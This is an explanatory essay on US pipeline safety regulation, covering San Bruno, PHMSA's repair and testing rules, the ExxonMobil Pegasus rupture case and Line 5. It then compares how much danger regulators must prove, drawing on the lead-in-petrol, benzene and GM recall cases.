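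Section 192.917(e)(3) of the federal regulations let an operator treat manufacturing and construction defects as stable, and so skip an assessment for them. The condition, which Kiefner quotes, was that the pressure had not risen above its highest level in the five years before the operator identified the area as high-consequence. If it had, the operator had to treat the pipe as a high-risk segment, and an industry standard called for a pressure test of the seam. The law therefore presumed that a seam was stable until the pressure exceeded its earlier maximum, and the operator did not have to produce any evidence of the seam's strength.

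PG&E raised the pressure at the Milpitas Terminal to 400 psig in 2003 and again in 2008 to set a five-year maximum for Line 132. The company's director of integrity management acknowledged at the NTSB hearing that this allowed it to keep treating manufacturing threats as stable. PG&E could then keep using an assessment method designed to find external corrosion and avoid seam inspections it might otherwise have had to do. A PHMSA official testified that the rule was never meant for that purpose. PG&E stopped the practice after the accident.

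The increases may even have done harm. Kiefner explains that if a pipe survives a brief rise in pressure, none of its flaws was about to fail at the earlier maximum, but the rise also shortens the fatigue life of the flaws that remain. However, the NTSB did not list the 2003 and 2008 increases as a cause of the rupture.

### The evidence against the old rule

The NTSB concluded that scientific studies did not support assuming stability in pipes that had never passed a test at 1.25 times the MAOP or more. It relied on two studies, both available before the accident. A 2004 report for the Gas Research Institute, an industry research body, found that operators could dismiss the risk of fatigue only if the pipe had passed a test at that level. The other was Kiefner's report, which the Department of Transportation commissioned and the gas industry's INGAA Foundation partly funded.

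Gas companies had argued that long service without a failure showed the remaining defects were stable. Kiefner gives the best physical case for their view. When the pressure nears a flaw's failure pressure, the metal left at the flaw slowly tears, and if the pressure stays high enough, the flaw eventually breaks. So any flaw close to failure should have broken early in the pipe's life, and those left after decades should have some margin.

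He then explains that this fails in practice because the argument depends on constant pressure, and operating pressures rarely stay constant. When the pressure drops, the metal around the crack is squeezed and loses some of its ability to stretch. When the pressure returns to its old maximum, the tearing can start again. A pipe can therefore weaken for years without exceeding its usual maximum pressure, which was the rule's only criterion.

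Kiefner did not conclude that every untested pipe was dangerous. Manufacturers had tested each length at the mill, usually for five to ten seconds, which removed the worst flaws. Defective pipe and seams accounted for 43 of 1,318 reportable gas pipeline incidents (3.3 percent) between 1985 and 2000, so the industry could reasonably call such failures rare. But ten of the 43 happened on pipes whose maximum allowable operating pressure rested on the grandfather clause, and a low rate across the whole network is weak evidence about a particular untested seam.

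Federal regulators did not always accept past service as enough evidence of safety. The Materials Transportation Bureau's *Testing Highly Volatile Liquid Pipelines* (1980) required older interstate pipelines carrying liquids that turn readily to gas either to pass a pressure test or to run at no more than 80 percent of a pressure they had held for four hours. Both options kept the proven pressure at least 1.25 times the operating pressure, so an operator could get the same margin by lowering the pressure instead of testing.

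Reducing the pressure in an old pipe seems to give less assurance than testing a new one, because the old pipe may already contain a deep crack. Kiefner calculated a minimum fatigue life of 61 years after a pressure reduction to 80 percent, compared with 111 years after a new pipe is tested at 1.25 times its operating pressure. For liquid pipelines, the eCFR also requires an operator's risk-based testing programme to include pressure tests of certain pipe made before 1970 if its seams are susceptible to failure. Seam susceptibility also mattered in the dispute over the Pegasus oil pipeline.

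### What changed after 2019

PHMSA's 2019 rule, which took effect on 1 July 2020, changed the evidence an operator needs to treat manufacturing and construction defects as stable. Previously, the required evidence was the absence of a failure. Under the revised section 192.917(e)(3), the segment must have passed a pressure test of at least 1.25 times the MAOP and have had no reportable incident from such a defect since. An operator can therefore no longer treat a seam of unknown strength as stable.

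The rule also requires operators of certain pipelines to reconfirm the MAOP if they lack traceable, verifiable and complete records to support it. After San Bruno, Congress had ordered a search of such records, and some operators turned out not to have them. The requirement covers many of the exempted old pipes if they operate at 30 percent or more of the steel's specified minimum yield strength, the stress it must withstand without stretching permanently. Operators can choose among six methods, including testing the pipe, lowering its pressure and replacing it.

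The NTSB had asked PHMSA to go further by deleting the grandfather clause and requiring every gas transmission pipeline built before 1970 to undergo a pressure test that starts with a short "spike" to an even higher pressure. But pressure tests are expensive and can interrupt the gas supply and damage the pipe. Emptying the pipe beforehand can also release a lot of methane.

Inspection tools that travel inside the pipe avoid most of these problems, and PHMSA encourages operators to use them. In 2017 they could pass through about two-thirds of interstate gas transmission mileage and half of intrastate mileage. Even where they fit, the tools have at best a 90 percent chance of detecting a given type of known defect, according to the NTSB, although repeated runs can improve the odds of finding a crack.

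Some pipes will also wait a long time for a first assessment. The 2019 rule extended assessments to more pipes outside high-consequence areas, including those near at least five occupied buildings or a major road. Operators have until July 2034 to first assess these pipes, and must reassess them at least every ten years after that. This schedule makes sense if most of the pipes are sound, but a pipe with a badly welded seam can stay in service at the same pressure until it is assessed.

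### When a defect needs immediate repair

An operator must repair a defect immediately only if it meets one of the triggers in the rules. At the time of San Bruno, one trigger was a predicted failure pressure at or below 1.1 times the MAOP. Engineers calculate that pressure from the size of the defect and the strength of the pipe. With a MAOP of 400 psig, this trigger required immediate repair of a defect predicted to fail at 440 psig, but not of one predicted to fail at 445 psig.

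That leaves little room for error. The NTSB pointed out that the devices protecting a pipe from excess pressure are allowed to let the pressure reach 10 percent above the MAOP, unless the strength of the steel sets a lower limit. The pressure in the example could therefore lawfully reach 440 psig while a flaw with a predicted failure pressure of 445 psig was still in the pipe. An untested old pipe might never have reached 440 psig before, so no one could tell from its history whether the predicted failure pressure was right.

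PHMSA tried to increase the margin for cracks in August 2022. Its *Pipeline Safety* (2022) added a trigger for immediate repair when a crack's predicted failure pressure was below 1.25 times the MAOP, or 500 psig in the example. If a crack just survived a test at 600 psig and then lost 5 psi of strength a year, the operator would have to repair it after 20 years under the new trigger, compared with 32 under the old one. The stricter trigger did not last, because PHMSA had not met its own burden of proof.

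### The regulator has to justify the rule

US law allows PHMSA to issue a safety standard only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. The agency must publish a cost-benefit analysis with the proposed standard and another with the final one, and a committee of experts reviews the first. PHMSA must therefore justify the cost of requiring operators to show that a pipe is safe before it can impose that requirement.

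The benefits of a safety rule are hard to estimate when the hazard seldom causes accidents. PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, observed in 2019 that the relatively good record of gas transmission pipelines made it difficult to project the effect of rare but severe events. Accidents on these pipelines killed 50 people between 1998 and 2017, 20 of them in the explosions at Carlsbad and San Bruno. The agency estimated that its 2019 rule would cost up to $32.7 million a year and described the benefits without quantifying them.

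A simple calculation shows why it might prefer not to. At $10 million per death, preventing all 50 would have been worth $25 million a year, less than the rule costs. This leaves out injuries, burned homes and lost gas. A single explosion in a crowded place could also change the result completely. Before the accident at Carlsbad, the same method would have given a much lower figure, although the pipes were no safer.

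The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA), which represents pipeline companies, generally supported the 2022 rule but challenged five of its standards. In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit struck down four of them, at least in part. Pan (2024) wrote for the court in *Interstate Natural Gas Association of America v. PHMSA* that the agency had failed to explain why the benefits of those standards outweighed their costs.

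PHMSA had said that the old threshold for immediate crack repair, a predicted failure pressure of 1.1 times the MAOP, did not provide an adequate safety margin. But it had not estimated the cost of raising the threshold to 1.25 times. It argued in court that its analysis had covered this cost by noting that operators already had to make such repairs. Pan replied that this was untrue, because a crack predicted to fail at 1.15 times the MAOP needed immediate repair only under the new rule.

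PHMSA made a similar mistake about seams. Manufacturers make some pipes by welding the edges of a steel plate together with an electric current. Older pipes were welded with low-frequency current and tend to have weaker seams. An existing industry standard required immediate repair when corrosion had thinned the metal along a low-frequency seam. PHMSA extended this requirement to high-frequency seams if the pipe was predicted to fail at a certain pressure, and claimed that the change added no cost. It told the court that high-frequency seams also had a high risk of failure. Pan answered that this argument concerned only the benefits of the change.

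The 2022 rule let operators postpone repairing a dent if an engineering analysis showed that it was not about to fail. They had to estimate the dent's remaining fatigue life, divide it by at least five, and check the dent again within that time. A dent with ten years left therefore needed another check within two. INGAA wanted to divide by two, which would have allowed five years. An industry publication supported any number from two to five, but PHMSA had neither explained why it chose the top of that range nor estimated the cost. INGAA asked the court to remove only this number, but the court removed the whole procedure for analysing dents because it doubted that PHMSA would have let operators postpone repairs without a deadline for another check.

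The fourth standard concerned substances in gas that can make it corrosive. PHMSA had reported nearly 150 corrosion-related incidents and $200 million in damage over 12 years, but it had said both that the standard would add no costs and that it might add some. The only standard left in place was a requirement for at least three excavations in certain inspections for corrosion cracks. The dispute over that standard was about a change of wording that PHMSA said had no practical effect.

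PHMSA may be able to adopt the same trigger again with a better analysis, because the court did not find that cracked pipes were safe with a smaller margin, and it left open how far the agency must separate the costs of related standards. But that could take years. The agency announced in August 2011 that it was considering changes, proposed them in 2016 and issued the final standards in 2022. The court struck down four of them two years later. It relied on a 2023 decision in a case brought by the trade group GPA Midstream, which says the case was the first successful challenge to a PHMSA cost-benefit analysis. Challenging that analysis is now a proven way for companies to attack a new safety rule without having to show that their pipes are sound.

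### Changes in 2025 and 2026

PHMSA reopened the question of repairs in May 2025 with an early request for comments. INGAA, AGA and GPA (2025), three gas industry groups, replied that the existing rules combined fixed requirements for all pipelines with risk-based ones for high-consequence areas, and that some of these rules had not been updated in years.

In January 2026 PHMSA completed a separate rule about pipes whose surroundings have become more populated. An operator may then have to confirm that the pipe's existing maximum allowable operating pressure is still acceptable, or lower it. For more than two decades, PHMSA had granted special permits that let some operators rely on integrity management instead of the traditional methods. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) made that option available by regulation for eligible segments from 16 March 2026. Operators that use it no longer need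 a special permit, so the regulator has one less opportunity to examine the evidence before a pipe stays at its existing pressure.

PHMSA's broader proposal in July, *Pipeline Safety* (2026), would sort defects in gas pipelines into those that need an immediate response, those that need a near-term response and all others. The near-term deadline would be one year for pipes under integrity management and two years for the rest. The law firm Van Ness Feldman notes that the proposal refers to "response" instead of "repair" criteria because an operator may first reduce the pressure temporarily. For example, if a flaw is expected to fail at 440 psig, lowering the operating pressure from 400 to 352 psig restores the ratio of failure pressure to operating pressure to 1.25 until the operator makes a permanent repair or other lasting fix.

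PHMSA criticises earlier criteria for using generic depth measurements that ignored the particular defect and how the pipeline operates. Kiefner's calculations support the criticism. In one 30-inch pipe, a flaw 5 inches long and 48 percent of the way through the wall would fail at about the same pressure as one 15 inches long and only 18 percent of the way through. A rule based on depth alone could require urgent repair of the short flaw but not the long one. PHMSA also says modern engineering methods let operators deal with defects more effectively and at lower cost. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *PHMSA Proposes Modernization of Repair Criteria for Gas and Hazardous Liquid Pipelines* (2026), reports that the agency expects its proposal to save about $390 million a year. Comments on the proposal were due by 8 September 2026.

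A calculated failure pressure is a better guide than the depth of a flaw, as long as the operator has the right information about the pipe. The calculation requires the wall thickness, the strength of the steel and the size of the flaw. An engineer who used PG&E's records for Line 132 would have analysed a seamless pipe, although the real one had a seam. A pressure test can find a weak seam without those records, because the seam will break if it cannot withstand the test pressure.

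## What happens when the operator and the regulator disagree about a pipeline hazard?

PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, can order an operator to test a pipe, reduce its pressure or shut it down before an accident if it first finds a hazard or an integrity risk. PHMSA has more difficulty penalising an operator that has studied a hazard and dismissed it. Before its oil pipeline burst in Mayflower, Arkansas, in 2013, ExxonMobil had concluded several times that the pipe's seam was not susceptible to failure. PHMSA fined the company for nine violations, but a federal appeals court struck down five of them, mainly because the rules only required the company to consider the risk.

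### Orders that need no accident

A corrective action order is one of three kinds of order PHMSA can issue for dangerous pipelines. To issue one, it must find that operating the pipeline "is or would be hazardous" to life, property or the environment. It has to consider relevant facts such as the pipe's age and manufacturer, the pressure, the local soil and the number of people nearby. It can then restrict or suspend the pipeline's use, or require tests, repairs or replacement. The operator normally has a chance to be heard first, but PHMSA can postpone the hearing if delay would likely cause serious harm.

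A safety order deals with a condition that threatens a pipeline's integrity but may not need immediate correction. PHMSA sends the operator a notice proposing specific measures, which can include inspections, tests and repairs.

Congress added the emergency order in 2016 for hazards that affect several operators at once, such as a serious flaw in pipe that many of them use. PHMSA must first find that an imminent hazard exists. It can then impose restrictions without notice or a hearing, but only as far as necessary to abate the hazard. It must also consider the effects on the economy and on customers' supply. If an operator petitions for review, the order lapses after 30 days unless PHMSA has decided the petition or finds in writing that the imminent hazard still exists.

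An imminent hazard is a condition with a substantial likelihood that death, serious injury or other grave harm may occur before a formal proceeding to reduce the risk could be expected to end. The definition gives no figure for "substantial", but a condition meets it more easily when the proceeding is slower. For example, if a seam has a 30 percent chance of failing within ten years, at a constant rate, the chance that it fails during a two-year proceeding is about 7 percent, compared with about 13 percent for a four-year one.

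PHMSA can make any of these findings without a past accident or rule violation, so it can act on a test result or on what it knows about a type of pipe. But the operator doesn't have to do anything until the agency makes its finding. Much of the evidence comes from the operator's own assessments, and in the Mayflower case the operator repeatedly concluded from them that the seam was sound.

### Eleven broken seams

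The burst pipeline, the Pegasus, carried crude oil 859 miles from Patoka, Illinois, to Nederland, Texas. Its northern section dated from 1947 and 1948 and included pipe with low-frequency welded seams, which tend to be weak in old pipes. PHMSA had warned operators about such pipe in 1988 and 1989. Battelle's *Comprehensive Study to Understand Longitudinal ERW Seam Failures* (2013) describes a propane pipeline with an electrically welded seam that ruptured near Carmichael, Mississippi, in 2007 and killed two people.

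Federal rules required ExxonMobil to reassess the Pegasus about every five years wherever a spill could affect a populated or environmentally sensitive area. The company had to use a method that could check the seam if the low-frequency pipe was "susceptible to longitudinal seam failure", but not otherwise. The rules did not explain how to decide whether pipe was susceptible. In 2004 PHMSA published a guide, known as the Baker Report, with a decision tree for making that judgment. When a seam had failed, the operator was to look for two causes: fatigue from repeated pressure changes, and corrosion concentrated along the seam. John Kiefner co-wrote the guide and later produced a study of gas pipelines that the NTSB used after San Bruno.

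*ExxonMobil Pipeline Company v. United States Department of Transportation* (Elrod, 2017) recounts that seams on the Pegasus pipeline had failed in pressure tests in 1969 and 1991, and that one had leaked about two gallons in service in 1984. ExxonMobil tested the pipe again in 2005 and 2006, and eleven more seams failed. The company replaced the broken lengths and had a metallurgist examine them. The metallurgist found no fatigue or seam corrosion, so the company attributed the failures to manufacturing defects and cold test water. It concluded that the pipe was not susceptible to seam failure, and reached the same conclusion in 2007, 2009 and 2011.

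In 2010 ExxonMobil inspected the pipe from the inside, but with tools that PHMSA considered unsuitable for checking seams. The company ran a tool designed for seams in late 2012 and early 2013. A contractor was still processing the data when the pipe burst on 29 March 2013.

About 5,000 barrels of oil spilled in a residential area. Twenty-two households had to leave, though nobody reported an injury. ExxonMobil estimated the property damage at $57.5 million. These figures come from PHMSA's final order of October 2015, which ExxonMobil Pipeline Company (2016) filed with the court.

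According to the order, the pipe passed a test in January 2006 at 1,091 psig, or 1.26 times its maximum operating pressure of 865 psig. Seven years later it failed at about 705 psig. If the seam that burst had been tested at the full 1,091 psig, it had lost at least 386 psi of strength, or more than 50 psi a year. ExxonMobil's fatigue calculations had predicted that the pipe would last far longer than any required interval between assessments.

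A laboratory that examined the pipe concluded that tiny cracks had probably formed soon after manufacture. The cracks joined while the pipe was in service, until the remaining wall could no longer withstand the pressure.

Four days after the rupture, PHMSA issued a corrective action order that suspended operation of the pipeline. As worded, the law would have let the agency act on the eleven test failures alone, if it had found that they made the pipe hazardous. In 2015 it found nine violations and imposed a $2,630,400 penalty, less than 5 percent of the estimated damage.

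### Looking for fatigue in brittle pipe

PHMSA accepted that the earlier failures showed no evidence of fatigue, but it thought ExxonMobil had drawn the wrong conclusion. The broken seams had cracked in a brittle way. Brittle steel has little resistance to fracture under stress, and PHMSA reasoned that it would not show the same signs of fatigue as more ductile steel, which stretches before it breaks. The program that ExxonMobil used to estimate the pipe's remaining life also assumed that the pipe would behave like ductile steel.

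To put the disagreement in numbers, suppose the engineers initially put the chance that the seam is dangerous at 50 percent, and that sound seams never show fatigue. If 90 percent of dangerous seams show it, finding none lowers the chance of danger to about 9 percent. If the steel is so brittle that only 10 percent of dangerous seams show it, finding none lowers the chance to only about 47 percent. The same laboratory result would therefore be good evidence of safety for the first kind of steel but almost none for the second.

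ExxonMobil could cite a passage in the Baker Report saying it was reasonable to certify a pipe as not susceptible if it had no fatigue-related failures. PHMSA cited another passage, under which a segment counted as susceptible if its seam had failed in service or in a pressure test. Kiefner gave evidence for ExxonMobil that the company had followed the guidance correctly and that test failures alone did not make a pipe susceptible.

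PHMSA responded by quoting an earlier paper, Kiefner (2002). In it, Kiefner interpreted the federal rule as requiring action only if serious seam problems were evident or could reasonably be anticipated. But according to the passages PHMSA quoted, a segment should be exempt from seam assessments only if it had no breaks in a test at 1.25 times its maximum operating pressure. It also had to have had no seam failures in service, except any entirely explained by a one-off event such as accidental overpressure. Eleven breaks would be hard to reconcile with the first condition.

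PHMSA seems to have been right about the engineering. The seam weakened greatly in service even though repeated fatigue calculations had predicted a long life. There was also evidence for PHMSA's view before the rupture, because ExxonMobil had known about the broken seams and their low toughness years earlier. The legal question was whether any rule had required the company to conclude that the pipe was susceptible.

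### A duty to consider

ExxonMobil asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn six of the nine violations. It had the burden of showing that PHMSA's decision was arbitrary, and in August 2017 it won on five of the six.

Under the rule, an operator "must consider" risk factors such as the seam type, the leak history and the results of earlier assessments. Elrod, writing for the court, took this to require a careful, informed, good-faith decision that reasonably took all the relevant factors into account. The rule was process-based rather than outcome-based, meaning that it specified what the operator had to consider and left the conclusion to the operator. The court found that ExxonMobil had met the requirement by analysing the seam repeatedly, following the Baker Report and consulting one of its authors.

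PHMSA had argued that no reasonable operator could have considered eleven seam failures and still decided the pipe was not susceptible to them. Elrod thought the agency was judging the company in hindsight. If a rupture proved that an operator had not considered the risk properly, every operator with a seam leak would be liable, however careful it had been. Congress, in Elrod's view, had not authorised that.

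The court's reasoning about brittleness was less convincing. It noted that, according to the Baker Report, all low-frequency welded pipe was prone to brittle cracking, and inferred that the decision tree "presumably" allowed for this. But a method intended for brittle pipe can still rely on a sign that such pipe seldom shows, and the court did not explain how the tree dealt with that problem. It held instead that PHMSA had to tell operators about such a flaw before penalising them for using the method.

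Fair notice was a second, independent ground for the decision. Before an agency can penalise a company, the company must be able to identify the expected standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's public statements. PHMSA had put the Baker Report on its website and in its enforcement manual, and had cited the report's method as acceptable in a 2006 case against another company, Kinder Morgan. Elrod acknowledged that the report contained conflicting passages, but held that ExxonMobil was entitled to rely on its description of the decision tree as "the means" of determining susceptibility.

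Judge Graves agreed with the majority that the company lacked fair notice, but he did not think the word "consider" was clear. He would have deferred to PHMSA's reading, because he found it implausible that the agency would write a rule so "toothless" that operators could decide for themselves whether they were complying. Under the majority's reading, an operator that ignored the broken seams, or studied them in bad faith, would still violate the rule. But an operator that follows published guidance is fairly safe from penalties even if the guidance is wrong.

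The court upheld the sixth violation, which concerned a false entry in ExxonMobil's risk assessment program. In 2011 the company recorded that it had successfully run a tool for finding cracks because it expected to run one soon, and it did not correct the entry when the inspection was delayed by about two years. The court nevertheless told PHMSA to reconsider the $783,300 penalty. The agency had treated the false entry as a cause of the spill, but when ExxonMobil did run the tool, the contractor could not identify the defect even after learning where the pipe had burst. PHMSA could therefore enforce a process-based rule against a false entry, which was easy to prove, but not against a doubtful judgement about the seam.

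A pressure test might have found the defect. If the seam's strength fell steadily from 1,091 psig in January 2006, it would have been about 820 psig five years later, and repeating the original test would have burst the seam. But the seam may have been stronger at first and lost most of its strength near the end. PHMSA's final order did not decide whether a test would have found the flaw.

Fair notice is a good reason not to fine a company that used a method the regulator had endorsed, but a much weaker reason to leave the pipe untested. A corrective action order requires a finding about the hazard, not the operator's compliance, so PHMSA can issue one even when it has no grounds for a penalty. It would still have to defend that finding if the operator challenged it.

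### The presumption in footnote 5

PHMSA had once put the burden of proof on the operator. In the opinion's fifth footnote, Elrod discussed a 1998 rule under which all electrically welded pipe made before 1970 "is deemed susceptible to longitudinal seam failures unless an engineering analysis shows otherwise". This rebuttable presumption applied to the same kind of pipe as the Pegasus. Federal Register (1998) explains that susceptible pipe of this age received the highest priority because it might fail and could cause larger spills.

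PHMSA cited the presumption in its final order, but the court called it obsolete. The 1998 rule concerned a one-time programme of pressure tests, and operators had until December 1998 to choose a risk-based alternative. According to the court, the presumption had no effect after that date. PHMSA did not include a similar presumption in the later integrity management rules that ExxonMobil was accused of breaking. The agency appeared to have dropped the argument by the time of the appeal.

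The presumption could have changed the dispute considerably, because ExxonMobil would have had to show that the seam was not susceptible, rather than only that it had considered the question. According to eCFR's *Pressure Testing*, the engineering analysis must consider the seam's leak history and available manufacturing information, which may include the steel's fracture toughness. The company would therefore have had to address its weakest point.

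Even so, ExxonMobil might have won. It could have offered its Baker Report analysis as the engineering analysis, and the presumption did not set a standard of proof for judging that analysis.

The 1998 text was still in the federal code in July 2026, with its December 1998 deadline.

### Rules that PHMSA could have written

The court gave two examples of outcome-based rules. PHMSA could have declared all pipelines with low-frequency welded seams susceptible to seam failure, or declared any such pipeline susceptible once a seam had failed in a test or in service. Either rule would have required ExxonMobil to use a method that could assess the seam.

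PHMSA already had a rule close to the second example for gas pipelines. If any pipe of this kind in the same pipeline system had had a seam failure, Code of Federal Regulations (2015) required the operator to choose a method that could assess the seam and to treat the segment as high-risk when scheduling assessments. The version that FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025 retains the rule and adds requirements for calculating how long a cracked seam will last. The rule did not apply to the Pegasus because it carried oil.

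| Rule | When the operator must check the seam | Effect on the Pegasus after the 2005–2006 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid pipeline rule | It concludes that the seam is susceptible | No check required, because ExxonMobil concluded that it was not |
| 1998 presumption, had it still applied | The pipe predates 1970 and no engineering analysis shows that the seam is not susceptible | Check required unless the company's analysis was good enough |
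| Court's first example | The pipe has a low-frequency welded seam | Check required |
| Court's second example | Such a seam has failed in a test or in service | Check required |
| Gas pipeline rule, had it applied | Such a seam has failed anywhere in the pipeline system | Check required |

PHMSA has not adopted either of the court's examples for liquid pipelines. As of July 2026, eCFR's *Pipeline integrity management in high consequence areas* still states that operators "must consider" the risk factors and contains no test for deciding whether a seam is susceptible. Operators must now include test failures in their analysis of a pipeline, and when they inspect the inside of a segment susceptible to cracks, they must use a tool that can detect them. These changes are useful, but the operator still decides whether the segment is susceptible. The seam tool that ExxonMobil ran also missed the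 Mayflower defect, so requiring a better type of tool does not guarantee that it will find a dangerous crack.

There are reasons to leave the decision to the operator. Old pipes vary, and the court's first rule would require seam checks even on pipes that had never had a problem. The second rule could discourage operators from running extra pressure tests, because a single broken seam would bring new obligations. But the second rule applies only after there is evidence of a problem with the pipe, and it requires an assessment, not a shutdown. That seems a modest requirement for a pipe with eleven broken seams.

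### The eroding riverbank at Line 5

In *Bad River Band v. Enbridge*, the Band sued in 2019 over a hazardous pipeline that had not yet ruptured on its land. The pipeline, Line 5, dates from 1953 and carries up to 540,000 barrels of oil a day, crossing about 12 miles of the Band's reservation in northern Wisconsin. Enbridge's rights to cross some parcels had expired in 2013. *Enbridge pipeline trespassed on Wisconsin tribal land, must be moved* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the Band warned a shutdown was necessary because spring rains had eroded a riverbank protecting the pipe.

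Enbridge (2026) told the court in January that it had safely transported oil across the reservation for more than 70 years. By the rule of three, even 70 years without a rupture cannot rule out a rate of 0.04 ruptures a year, and for most of that time more of the riverbank was in place.

In June 2023 District Judge William Conley ordered Enbridge to pay $5.15 million, plus a further sum for continuing trespass, and gave it three years to stop using the parcels where it lacked valid rights. According to a later order in *Bad River v. Enbridge*, his injunction also required a monitoring and shutdown plan. Such a plan can tie a shutdown to conditions at the riverbank, so nobody has to prove in advance when the pipe will fail.

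Enbridge asked for a stay of the June 2026 shutdown date, and the US Justice Department supported the request. Conley granted the stay in late February until the Seventh Circuit ruled on the appeals, according to Enbridge's *Favorable decision for Line 5 in Wisconsin District Court* (2026).

On 30 July 2026, the Seventh Circuit agreed that Enbridge was trespassing and had to remove the pipeline, but rejected the Band's nuisance claim because federal law preempted it. The Band therefore won because Enbridge's land rights had expired, without having to prove the pipeline was dangerous. A community whose pipeline operator has valid land rights could not use that argument. If its nuisance claim was also preempted, it would depend largely on PHMSA to find the pipeline hazardous.

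The court also found the three-year timetable too aggressive. Stempel reports that the court was concerned about harm to consumers and about a 1977 treaty with Canada on cross-border pipelines. Madison365's *Federal appeals court affirms Enbridge's Line 5 pipeline is trespassing* notes that the ruling removed the fixed deadline. Judge Michael Scudder wrote that the extra time "does not reflect our approval of the company's behavior". The district court must also recalculate the damages.

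Enbridge began building a route around the reservation in February 2026. The Band objects that the new route lies upstream, so a spill could still flow through its land and into the wild rice beds near Lake Superior. WUWM's *Wisconsin tribe continues legal fight against Enbridge pipeline* reports that the Band has challenged state and federal permits. Construction through the waterways paused after 1,900 gallons of drilling fluid spilled on 27 June.

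Jones (2026) reports in *Line 5 Permits Face New Tests in Two States* that the existing pipeline failed near Saxon, Wisconsin, in August and that a federal safety order followed. Jones's description could refer to any of PHMSA's three orders. By 13 November the case was back with the district court. Owens (2026) reports in *Judge Greenlights Line 5 Updates As Reroute Nears End* that the judge will let both sides provide updates on the new route.

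## How much danger must a regulator show when nobody has been hurt?

A regulator that carries the burden of proof can usually act before anyone has been hurt, but how much danger it must show varies widely. In England, a prosecutor may need to show only a possibility of danger to the public. The US workplace regulator must show that a significant risk probably exists, and it lost a case about a known cause of leukaemia because it had not tried to show this.

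### Lead in petrol

Refiners used to add lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and cars released it in their exhaust. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in stages, and Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued. The average was to be no more than 0.5 grams a gallon by 1979, according to an early ruling in the case (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

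Nobody doubted that lead was poisonous in large doses. But people took it in from food, water and old paint as well as from exhaust, so the EPA could not isolate the harm that exhaust had done. The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm.

A three-judge D.C. Circuit panel first ruled for the companies, two to one. The full court set that ruling aside and upheld the restrictions in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that "endanger" means less than actual harm. A hurricane endangers a town in its path even if it misses. The court also gave weight to the EPA's own reading of the words and to Congress's decision to drop a requirement for factual findings, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) summarises.

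Wright let the EPA show a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe, so a small chance of a great harm could be enough. A rule that covered only probable harm would cover a 60 percent chance of one death but not a 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths, which is ten deaths on average.

Because the law was precautionary and the science uncertain, the court did not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but it did not allow the regulator to act on hunches or wild guesses.

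### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and a raw material for many chemicals, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The studies that linked benzene to leukaemia mostly involved much higher exposures, and Environmental Law Reporter summarises the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best".

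OSHA relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. It assumed that no level of exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as companies could feasibly go. Congress had not clearly placed this burden of proof on industry.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). At the hearing, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," according to *Safety Law-Occupational Safety and Health-The Benzene Case*. He then wrote the plurality opinion against OSHA, which had the most support on the winning side but not a majority of the court.

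The statute defines a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean risk-free, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that a workplace was unsafe before regulating it. According to the US Supreme Court's syllabus, the plurality required OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk.

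Like the regulator in the pipe example, OSHA has to be more than 50 percent sure that the risk is significant, but the risk itself may be far below 50 percent.

Stevens gave two examples to illustrate "significant" risk. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2 percent benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them.

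The examples also differ in that one concerns a single drink and the other regular exposure. Someone who takes five such drinks a day for 70 years has about 128,000 of them, which raises the lifetime risk to roughly 1 in 7,800. If 225 million people drank that much, about 410 would die each year. A risk figure is therefore of little use as a legal threshold unless the rule specifies the period of exposure and how many people are exposed.

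OSHA lost because it had not tried to show that the risk at 10 parts per million was significant. It did not need to calculate an exact probability or wait for deaths. Stevens allowed it to use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even if those assumptions overstated the risk.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four dissenters, objected that the significant-risk requirement did not come from the statute. He thought the available data did not allow a reliable estimate of the risk at low exposures, and that Congress had meant OSHA to act despite such uncertainty. Under the plurality's rule, workers would bear the risk while scientists gathered more evidence.

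Later events partly supported both sides. OSHA estimated the risk and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, so it could meet the requirement. But by then many workers had spent seven more years under the old limit.

### Broken wheels and steering arms

US law requires a vehicle maker to recall cars with a defect "related to motor vehicle safety", meaning a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The government must therefore prove both a defect and an unreasonable risk. General Motors disputed both in a series of cases in the 1970s.

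In 1968 federal investigators began looking into reports of broken wheels on GM pickup trucks. According to the trial court's opinion in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, GM admitted that the number of failures was "significant" but blamed the owners. The dispute was mainly about overloading.

On appeal, the D.C. Circuit held in 1975 that the government could prove a defect from the record of failures alone, without explaining what was wrong with the metal. The government had to show a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from misuse that GM could have foreseen but excluding those from ordinary wear. "Significant" meant only more than a trivial number, which could be a small share of the wheels. As the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in a 1987 case, this showing created a presumption of a defect in the whole class of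 vehicles, which GM then had to rebut.

The second dispute concerned pitman arms, steering parts in some Cadillacs. When an arm breaks, the driver can no longer steer. GM argued that the arms mostly broke at low speed, in manoeuvres such as parking, and so caused few injuries. The trial judge agreed that there was no unreasonable risk, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1977 that the government should have won without a trial. It held that failures in such a vital part were enough to show an unreasonable risk unless GM could prove otherwise. Leventhal, who had written the heptachlor opinion the previous year, also rejected the judgment for GM but wanted a retrial.

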